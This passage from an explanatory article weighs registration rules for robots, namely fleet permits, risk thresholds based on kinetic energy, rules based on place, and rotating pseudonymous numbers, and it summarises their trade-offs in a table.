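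Registration could also depend on risk. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their scheme for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, and for activities such as driving, where encounters with strangers are inevitable. For physical machines, weight and speed are easier to measure than intelligence. A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has about 34 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), compared with 315 joules for a 70-kilogram humanoid running at 3 metres a second. A limit between those figures would require only the humanoid to be registered. It would also exempt a light drone filming through a bedroom window, so machines with cameras might need a separate rule.

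A rule based on place is easier to enforce, because a police officer can see that a robot is on a public street. The same robot would not have to be registered while it stayed in its owner's home or a warehouse.

Pseudonymous registration would give owners more privacy. The machine would show a number that the public couldn't trace, and the registry would reveal the owner only under a legal order. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by card. The shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the link to the cardholder private unless legally compelled to disclose it.

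A household robot's number would also have to change regularly, like a car's pseudonym certificates. Otherwise, neighbours who saw the robot leave the same front door every morning would soon know whose number it was. A printed plate can't change, so the robot would need a small screen or a radio broadcast, and a witness would have to note the time as well as the number.

| Rule | What the authority records | Main advantage | Main gap |
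|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet permit | Company, contact details and area | One record covers a whole fleet | Privately owned machines |
| Registration by risk | Heavy, fast or otherwise risky machines and their operators | Leaves out most toys and small projects | Harm from machines below the limit |
| Registration by place | Machines used in public and their operators | Officers can easily see where it applies | Harm on private property |
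| Pseudonymous number | Operator's identity, which only a legal order can open | Protects owners from casual tracing | Slow to identify an operator |

The law could combine these rules. A company that uses public pavements for profit has a weak claim to anonymity, so the law could require its robots to carry its name and phone number. Someone whose robot fetches their shopping has a much stronger claim, so their robot could carry a changing number instead. An injured pedestrian could still trace the owner through a court, and the registry could forward urgent messages in the meantime without identifying the owner.
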